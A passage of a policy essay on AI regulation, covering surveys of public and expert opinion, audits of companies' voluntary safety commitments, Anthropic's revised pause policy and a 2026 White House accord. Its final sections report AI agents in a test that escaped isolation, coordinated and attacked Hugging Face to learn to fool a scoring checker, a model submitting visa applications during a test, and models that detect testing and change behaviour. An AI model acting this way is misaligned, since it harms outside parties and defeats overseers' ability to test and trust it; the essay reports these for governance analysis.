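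Despite support for more regulation, 53 percent of the experts and 62 percent of the public in the Pew survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Similarly, 55 percent of the experts and 59 percent of the public doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. So neither side of the dispute can claim that the public trusts its preferred regulator.

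The experts' answers also depended on where they worked.

| Share with little or no confidence in | Experts at universities | Experts at private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |

Company experts trusted both the government and companies more than academics did, but they doubted the government more than companies, while academics doubted companies slightly more. Only 21 percent of the experts, or roughly 210 people, worked at private companies, but the 21-point gap in trust in companies is much too large to be chance. The 8-point gap in trust in government is close to what chance could produce in a group that small, and McClain and colleagues, who wrote the report, treat the two groups' views of government as similar.

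Because the groups differ so much, the overall figure for experts depends on how many of each answered. Academics outnumbered company staff by about three to one, and 55 percent of all the experts doubted companies. If the two groups had been equal in size, the share would have been just under 50 percent, which is not a majority.

"Private company" is also a broad category, which could cover both a scientist at Google DeepMind and an engineer who predicts demand for a supermarket chain. Nobody has published a representative survey of frontier developers' staff, so it is not known how common the dissenting employees' worries are. The companies could commission one, but employees might not trust their employer to keep their answers anonymous. An embedded evaluator with access to the staff list would be better placed to run it.

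Non-response is another problem. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 experts and about 13 percent answered, many after it began offering a $25 gift card. The public's response rate was lower, at 3 percent when refusals to join the survey panel are counted. But pollsters know from the census how many Americans are old, female or without a degree, so they can give more weight to groups that answered too rarely. There is no census of AI experts, so Pew reported their answers unweighted and warned that the results represent only the people who responded.

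### Speed, responsibility and the biggest worries

O'Donovan's team at University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers around the world and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 77 percent came from people at universities or research organisations. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited.

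Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that four in ten of the researchers surveyed opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent were in favour. This opposition does not establish support for a pause, since it could include both researchers who wanted to halt all training and those who wanted only another month of testing. The survey did not ask whether governments should regulate AI.

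Respondents who considered artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) inevitable were more likely to favour speed. They were also more likely to name an existential threat or a loss of control as their main worry, although only 5 percent did.

Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their effects on the world. People who favor regulation, self-regulation or leaving everything to lawsuits could all agree with that statement, so the result is not clear evidence of support for regulation. Most respondents also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

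The team came closest to asking about a binding rule with a question on training data. Only a quarter of respondents would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Forty-seven percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first. This small gap suggests that industry researchers do not oppose every restriction on their employers, even if they trust those companies more than academics do.

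O'Donovan and colleagues make a stronger claim than their evidence supports about existential risk, the danger that dominates the debate over frontier models. When they asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named an existential risk such as human extinction. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But even the most common answer, malicious use, came from 11 percent. The question recorded only each person's top worry, and someone who put fraud first may still have considered extinction a serious possibility.

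Asking researchers for probabilities gives a very different impression. In 2023, a team led by Katja Grace asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. O'Donovan's team fairly objects that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. Still, a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a lot of regulation even if it were nobody's main worry.

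### A survey about AI that can feel

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a much wider gap between researchers and the public. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults. They found that 66 percent of the public supported immediate government regulation, compared with 41 percent of the researchers. Another 40 percent of the researchers opposed it.

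These figures are easy to misread because the question was only about AI systems with *subjective experience*, meaning systems that perceive and feel things from their own point of view. The median researcher put the chance that any such system existed in 2024 at 1 percent, so a researcher could reasonably oppose regulating them immediately and still want strict rules for models that help people build biological weapons. When Pew asked about regulating AI in general, experts and the public gave nearly the same answer.

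The researchers seem to have objected mainly to the timing. Seventy-eight percent of them disagreed with the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, compared with 70 percent of the public. Most opposed a government ban.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether developers should start putting safeguards in place now. Among researchers, 68 percent agreed, 27 points more than wanted immediate government regulation. Among the public, 85 percent agreed, a gap of 19 points. Few other figures allow a comparison between support for company action and support for government action. These results fit the view that companies should move first and the law should follow, but people who wanted mandatory safeguards could have agreed too, because the question about developers did not specify which safeguards or whether a law should require them.

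### Local officials

Officials' views matter because officials turn public demand into law. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Pooling the surveys gives about 65 percent, which hides this rise.

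OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republican officials and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues expect that further sudden advances could cause similar increases, though other events that year may have contributed to this increase.

Of the officials, 72 percent supported regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but 58 percent rejected a universal basic income as a response to AI, so they were not simply agreeing with every proposal. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not.

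Local officials do not regulate frontier developers, and their opinions are weak evidence of how senators will vote. But local decisions can influence state law, as when Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape legislation in Washington state.

### Recent polls of American voters

Polls from 2026 show strong support for binding rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June that 78 percent of voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, while 14 percent preferred no regulation. The institute advocates stronger AI policy, and this comparison was the most favorable to mandatory standards, since hardly anyone in the debate wants no rules at all. But mandatory standards also beat every other alternative in the poll.

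A Verasight poll asked voters to choose a level of AI regulation. Significant regulation was the choice of 57 percent, while 34 percent wanted some and 9 percent wanted a minimum. Among Republicans, 54 percent wanted significant regulation, and pharmaceuticals was the only other industry for which most of them did. "Significant" could mean anything from a duty to report incidents to a government licence, so the poll gives only a vague measure of how much regulation people want.

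Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters. They generally favoured safety rules even if the rules slowed development, including when the question mentioned the risk of losing America's lead to China. This is useful evidence against an argument opponents of regulation could make, that support disappears once voters hear America might fall behind. Voters might still react differently if China did take the lead, because respondents give up nothing by accepting that risk in a poll.

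### How a conjoint experiment works

Most people will tell a pollster they want AI to be safe, and many will also say they want innovation. In a *conjoint experiment*, they have to choose between policy packages, so researchers can work out how much each part of a package matters to them.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side. Every proposal had three features, each with two possible versions:

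- its aim was either to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation
- its authors were either government authorities or technology firms
- it applied either nationally or internationally

Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked one proposal and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

A single choice between two proposals cannot show which feature decided it. Someone who preferred a national safety rule written by firms to an international innovation rule written by the government might have chosen it for its aim despite disliking that firms wrote it, or because firms wrote it despite disliking its aim. But a computer assigned the features at random, so across thousands of pairs, safety proposals had the government as their author as often as innovation proposals did. If people still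 chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason.

Participants chose about 56 percent of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44 percent of those that aimed at innovation. This 12-point gap understates their preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, participants chose the safety proposal roughly 60 percent of the time.

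### Who should write the rules

The preference for government over firms as the author was only about a quarter as large, at roughly 3 points. By the same calculation, government proposals won about 53 to 47 when the authors differed. Screen position had a larger effect, with participants choosing the first proposal, in the left-hand column, 56 percent of the time. Randomisation stops this habit from distorting the results, but people do not hold a preference very firmly if it affects their choices less than screen position does.

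The preference for government was also weaker at the start. It was 4 points stronger on the second topic participants considered, and 3 points stronger on the third, than on the first. Since the average over all three was only about 3 points, people seem to have had almost no preference when they began. They may have formed one as they thought about the choice, which would make the later answers more meaningful, or they may have settled on a quick rule to get through the remaining questions.

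About 39 percent of participants failed a demanding attention check. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them, the preferences ran in the same directions and were slightly stronger, so careless answers probably weakened the measured effect rather than creating it.

The averages also conceal differences between countries.

| Country | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|
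| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

Respondents in all seven countries put safety ahead of innovation, although in China the difference was small enough to be chance. Americans and Chinese, whose countries lead in AI, were the only groups that did not favour international rules. This is a problem for Burnham's compact and the last of Amodei's three steps, which both depend most on those two countries.

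Participants preferred government authors for rules on policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. This would make sense if people think that whoever runs an activity should write its rules, since governments run police forces and armies while firms run most workplaces. By that reasoning, people might not much mind frontier developers writing the rules for training their own models. But they might instead see a dangerous model as closer to a weapon than to office software, and prefer that governments write the rules. The experiment did not cover the training or release of frontier models, so it cannot show which comparison people would make.

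The study also compared only who wrote the rules, not who enforced them. If Congress copied an industry standard into law, firms would have written the rules and a government agency would enforce them. A participant who accepted rules written by firms may have imagined something like this, which is close to supervised self-regulation. Participants always chose between two regulations, and even the less popular versions received average ratings above the midpoint. The results are therefore good evidence that people want rules that put safety first, but weak evidence that they reject a role for companies.

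### Trust in governments and companies

Two studies differ on whether trust explains support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither kind of trust was clearly linked to support for regulating AI once they took other characteristics into account.

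The studies may differ on trust because they asked different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which is mild enough that even people who trust companies could agree. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans, which would hurt the companies. Trust may affect how strict people want rules to be much more than whether they want any. Both studies found that people who see AI as risky want more regulation, so a serious accident would probably raise demand for it whatever people thought of the regulator.

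Many people would apparently rather have AI regulated by a government they distrust than by the industry itself. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans, Germans and Britons all preferred rules written by the government to rules written by firms.

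### Whether voluntary rules reduce the demand for law

The forestalling model predicts that companies can avoid a law by doing just enough voluntarily. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran experiments on three groups that can press for regulation (voters, activists and government officials) and measured how each responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes.

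Demand for stricter law fell in all three groups. Modest programmes reduced it even among activists, who have the most reason to be suspicious and the most practice at checking the details. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

If the same holds for AI, a joint accord like the one that executives signed at the White House in September would weaken the demand for law more than any single company's safety framework would. The industry would also have a reason to bring reluctant companies into such an accord, even if that meant weakening its terms. More companies would then be making promises, which might look like progress while reducing the chance that anyone could enforce them.

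No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI. Researchers could easily do so by describing the White House accord to one randomly chosen group, telling a second nothing, and asking everyone whether Congress should pass Senator Warner's bill. A third group could read about a company breaking its promises, to see whether the effect persists.

The effect may be weaker for AI than in the environmental experiments. Most Americans in the Pew survey already doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly, so another promise might not impress them. The heads of several AI companies are also asking for legislation, which makes it harder to present their voluntary measures as a substitute. However, voters can see whether a river is clean but cannot check what happens inside a company that trains AI models, so they may either dismiss its promises or take them on trust.

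The link that Bullock and his co-authors found between trust in AI companies and opposition to restrictions is consistent with forestalling, since promises could make people trust the companies more and therefore want less regulation. But people who dislike regulation for other reasons may just be more inclined to trust companies, and only an experiment could separate the two explanations.

### What public opinion can settle

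How much risk to accept is partly a question about values, and the public has a strong claim to be heard on it. Members of the public would bear most of the losses from a large accident, and they do not need to understand machine learning to have a say in whether faster progress is worth the danger. Lundgren and Tallberg add the practical argument that people are more likely to trust and obey rules that match their preferences.

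Researchers appear to want a narrower role for the public. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's fuller report on O'Donovan's survey, found that they wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", helping to decide how to use AI systems but having less influence over which systems researchers build. This division is reasonable for most software, but it works badly for a model that could cause harm before anyone uses it, because the decision to build the model already exposes the public to that risk.

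Whether a licence or an audit would prevent accidents is a factual question, and both 78 percent of voters and most AI researchers can be wrong about it. Researchers know more than voters about how models fail, but their work teaches them very little about how government agencies fail. A majority against regulation also would not show that developers could operate safely without it.

Polls have a serious weakness even as a measure of political demand, because they record what people prefer but rarely how much they care. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", the highest share for any issue in the survey, and the figure was 22 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to switch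 their vote because of it. Stigler's argument about small, organised groups applies here, because a senator who blocks a popular AI bill may lose very few votes, while the companies it would have regulated will certainly remember who blocked it.

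## Whether companies have kept their voluntary promises

More than half of both the experts and the public in Pew's survey doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly. AI companies have made enough public promises since 2023 for outsiders to test whether that doubt is justified, although only part of the evidence is public.

The first large set of voluntary commitments came in July 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration secured them from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration also planned an executive order and bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

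The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models can do, study risks to society and work on problems such as climate change. They said they intended to keep all eight commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

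### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive audit of these commitments. They were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the team split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. One commitment became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

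The team then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the team found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The 16 companies received 480 scores in total. The team ignored leaks and press reports, so the scores depended on what each company chose to publish about itself.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, equivalent to four. However, Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the first seven companies had signed seventeen months before it.

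The average is also a poor measure of how frontier developers did, because it includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. The top six scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. With three indicators per company, that average equals about 8 of a possible 48 points. Those points all went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so even these five documented only about half of what they had promised on security.

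### Why a zero may mean silence

One of the three security indicators is a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who tries to copy the weights. A company that runs an excellent programme but publishes nothing about it, because a description would help a thief, scores 0, the same as a company with no programme. A company with a mediocre programme scores 1 if it mentions the programme in a blog post.

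Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private. The true rate of compliance on weight security could be 100 percent if every company that scored zero complied without saying so, or below 17 percent if some companies did not do what they claimed. The audit therefore measures how much companies have disclosed, and a low score is a reason to ask a company for evidence rather than accuse it of breaking its word.

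Some companies also scored zero because the promise suited them poorly. A few signatories mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Meta publicly released the weights of its main models at the time, although it still had to protect them before release. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could say that the promises had never applied to it.

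High scores can also mislead. In July 2023 OpenAI separately promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, and people familiar with the team's requests told the magazine Fortune that the team never received that share. An audit based on company documents would miss a failure like this one, which people could identify only because OpenAI had promised a specific share.

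Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence, fit the kind of company that signs, and let the public verify them. They suggest that companies publish a report after six months on what they have done to keep each promise. Companies could often do this with little downside. For example, a developer could let an outsider confirm that its insider-threat programme exists without revealing how it works.

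### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that were harder to keep, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

It is easy to check whether a company has published its framework. In December 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. Some of the other eight were not building frontier models, which makes the omission less dangerous, but they had still promised to publish. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took about six.

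Whether a company has followed its framework is often a matter of interpretation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a full safety report until late April. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the March version as experimental, replied that it was fulfilling them. The parliamentarians have the better argument, because an experimental label does not make a model less dangerous to the people using it. But the commitments set no deadline for reporting after a release, so Google could delay without clearly breaking them.

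A company can also publish a framework on time, follow it exactly and still do very little. In late 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how developers manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and most did not specify the capabilities at which the company would stop development. The second omission matters more here because stopping was the companies' most important promise in Seoul.

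SaferAI graded written policies, so its scores can be too low for a company that does more than it has written down and too high for one that does less. In its criteria, SaferAI also assumes that methods from older industries suit AI. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail from thousands of earlier valves, but nobody has comparable data on a model escaping its developer's control. A company might therefore be unable to give the number SaferAI wanted.

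### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

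Google DeepMind responded that it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable. xAI sent the news agency Reuters what looked like an automatic reply that accused the "legacy media" of lying.

The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and a panel with different views might have given higher grades. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves, since the same experts applied the same standard to every company. The ranking also broadly matches the 2023 audit, in which the frontier developers that publish most scored highest. But both methods reward publication, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

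OpenAI's 83 percent in one exercise and C+ in the other are compatible. The 83 percent measures its disclosures against what it promised, while the C+ measures the company against what experts think a safe company would do. Defenders of self-regulation can fairly cite the 83 percent as evidence that a large developer will document most of what it agreed to, and critics can fairly cite the C+ as evidence that it did not agree to enough.

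### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most ambitious promise of any frontier developer, which was to pause training if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set out those requirements in AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. The only stated exception to the pause was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic would then consult governments before loosening its rules.

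The second version, in October 2024, added an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge this publicly and to press the American government for regulation.

Anthropic changed the policy again in May 2025, about a week before it first applied the third safety level to a model. The amended security requirement no longer included protecting the weights from some employees who already had access to systems handling them. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since protecting weights from trusted staff is extremely difficult. But when a company relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it, all its other requirements become less believable.

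The third version, in February 2026, removed Anthropic's promise to pause development on its own. The company now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

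The best argument for this change is that a lone pause might leave the world less safe. If Anthropic led by three months and stopped for a year, rivals who kept working at the same speed would catch up after three months. For the remaining nine months, companies with possibly weaker safeguards would have the most capable models, and Anthropic's researchers could no longer study systems at the frontier. Gan's model is only slightly more favourable to a lone pause. The new promises are also easier to check. Outsiders can see every few months whether a risk report has appeared, but they could have tested the pause promise only in a crisis.

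However, Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The promise was valuable because it would hold when stopping was hard, and competition makes stopping hard. Every developer can give the same reason for continuing, so if the reason is good enough for one, none of them will stop first. A visible pause by a leading company could also have warned governments more effectively than an essay. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals sometimes respond to a company's restraint by holding back too, so Anthropic may have given up a chance to get others to slow down.

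The argument about competitors is sound, but it supports a different policy from the one Anthropic adopted. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever its main rivals agreed to do the same under outside verification. That would have removed the danger of stopping alone while still binding the company. The new version instead depends on Anthropic's own opinion of who is leading and how large the risk is, which an outsider could hardly ever prove insincere. The change is harder to defend because Anthropic's earlier promise to the Seoul summit contained no exception for competitors. Amodei's public call for the whole industry to slow down answers part of the criticism, but it came in September, about seven months after the company dropped its commitment.

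An auditor would have trouble recording any of this as a breach, because Anthropic changed the promise openly and nobody has shown that the conditions for a pause were met before then. A company can therefore avoid breaking its commitments by rewriting each one before it becomes burdensome. OpenAI had already allowed itself to change its commitments in April 2025, when it adopted an exception for rivals' releases.

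California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but they can still weaken them if they publish the new version with a justification. The law may even encourage this, because a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Minimum standards in the law would remove that incentive, at least for the subjects they covered.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

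The newest promises date from 29 September 2026 and are in "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The first point is a set of "robust" internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into systems. This is a direct response to the summer's incidents. But each company designs its own controls, so "robust" could mean continuous monitoring at one company and a weekly review at another.

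The companies also have to give the staff responsible for these controls enough authority to use them. This may be the most important clause, because a monitoring team that can only give advice will not stop a release. It is also very hard to check from outside, since a company can truthfully say that its safety team is allowed to stop a training run, but nobody will learn whether the team can do so in practice until it tries.

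Third, an independent external auditor would assess whether the controls work. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful firms need protection from competitors who undercut them with poor work. Both have a commercial interest in rules that would favour established auditors, but they are probably right, because each developer, like Enron, will hire its own auditor.

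Under the last clause, a committee of each company's directors evaluates the reports of internal and external auditors. This adds authority, because directors can overrule a chief executive. However, their legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, and they have as little financial incentive as managers to prevent harm to people outside the company. The clause also changes little at OpenAI, which made its safety committee an independent board committee in 2024.

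The accord has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote his prediction that the companies would be "policing each other" in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The companies would certainly like to catch each other breaking it, but Google cannot see into OpenAI's training runs any better than the public can. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories left room for a later law.

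Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation. He called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start and said it would not be the only thing the companies did.

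In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) says accountability requires that someone can observe what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. The external auditor could do the first and the board committee some of the second, but nothing in the accord provides for consequences. Rost rated six ways of governing AI and considered voluntary commitments the weakest design, although they are the one in use for the most capable systems. These ratings are one analyst's judgment.

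### What has happened since September

The government has actively followed up on companies' voluntary promises. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. By mid-October it had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

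The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Step | Date agreed in December | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
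| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a training run or a release |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit | Who can dismiss the auditor, and what the audit finds |
| Board committee | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What the directors do about a bad report |

These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone will be able to check by February whether a company has hired an auditor. But the easiest steps to verify are also the least informative, and a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit. The companies will hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and each audit will cover standards the company wrote itself.

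The accord also shares a problem that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which is that it applies the same steps to quite different businesses. Nvidia trains some models, but it mainly sells the chips that others use to train theirs. An audit of Nvidia's own models would not cover its influence on how fast other companies can develop AI.

In August the administration and leading AI companies agreed on another voluntary arrangement, a framework for government review of frontier models. Compliance with it is even harder to assess because, as Fortune (2026) reported, officials did not plan to publish the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable if the reviews deal with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but without the text, outsiders cannot tell which models the companies agreed to submit or check whether they have submitted them.

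### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei's September promise to admit embedded evaluators went further than an annual audit. The steps Anthropic and OpenAI have clearly taken are narrower. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems. OpenAI asked METR to audit the Hugging Face incident and later dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

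An incident review starts after something has gone wrong and usually covers the questions the company has agreed to. An embedded evaluator could notice, before any harm occurred, that a team had skipped a test or that managers had shortened one to meet a release date. The METR reviews are evidence that the companies will let outsiders examine embarrassing events, but they don't show how either company would treat an embedded evaluator.

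To judge whether a company has kept this promise, outsiders need to know when the evaluator started, which systems and meetings the evaluator can access, whether the evaluator can publish without permission, and who can end the arrangement. On a yes-or-no scorecard, a company would earn a 1 for announcing that an evaluator had started, whatever the terms were. The right to publish is probably the most revealing term, because an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish can improve its decisions from within but cannot give the public an independent account of them.

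Rost points out that recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour. Even an evaluator with full access can therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still not know how the model will behave afterwards. The company can keep its promise without fulfilling the promise's purpose, and only better testing methods can solve this problem.

### What companies would have done anyway

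According to the audits, frontier developers have documented more than half of what they promised in 2023. They do best on work that brings good publicity, such as research and public reports, and have shown much less about security. Their most burdensome promise is to stop when they cannot control a risk. Most have not defined when it would apply, and Anthropic has withdrawn its version.

None of this measures what the promises achieved. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and began offering rewards for reporting flaws in April. It promised the White House both kinds of measure in July. Wang and colleagues' automated search for more evidence covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Some of the conduct that counts as keeping a promise may therefore be older than the promise. The promise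 could still have mattered by making it embarrassing to stop, but a company would score 1 whether or not the promise had that effect.

To isolate the effect of the promise, a researcher would need scores from before the signing and a group of similar companies that never signed. If signatories had risen from 35 to 53 percent while the others rose from 20 to 30 percent, the signatories would have gained 8 points more, and the promise might explain that difference. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, but the White House first approached the industry's leaders, who had more staff, more public attention and more reason to fear a law. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories scored higher, which could reflect any of these differences.

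The threat of law further complicates the comparison. An auditor would record the same compliance for a company that kept its promises only to forestall regulation as for one that kept them out of conviction, but the two would behave very differently once the threat receded.

The 2026 accord offers a slightly better test of whether signing changes what companies do, because Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. If both have external safety auditors by next summer, the signatures probably made little difference. If only the six signatories do, the accord may have worked, but the companies willing to sign may also have been the ones most willing to hire an auditor.

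## What the incidents and self-imposed halts of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested attacked people and computer systems unconnected to the tests. That year, developers also halted or delayed some of their own work. Defenders of self-regulation argue that the companies found the problems, disclosed them and stopped at their own expense. Critics answer that the problems arose before anyone acted, that the halts were short, and that rivals were free to continue.

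### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models, including a research model it never intended to release, could hack software. It ran many copies of each model as separate *agents*, which work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

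The agents seem to have cheated because they could not solve their tasks honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93 percent of the problems mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers anyway. But METR concluded from their written reasoning that they expected the scoring software to check their method as well, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the software. OpenAI's version of the software did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

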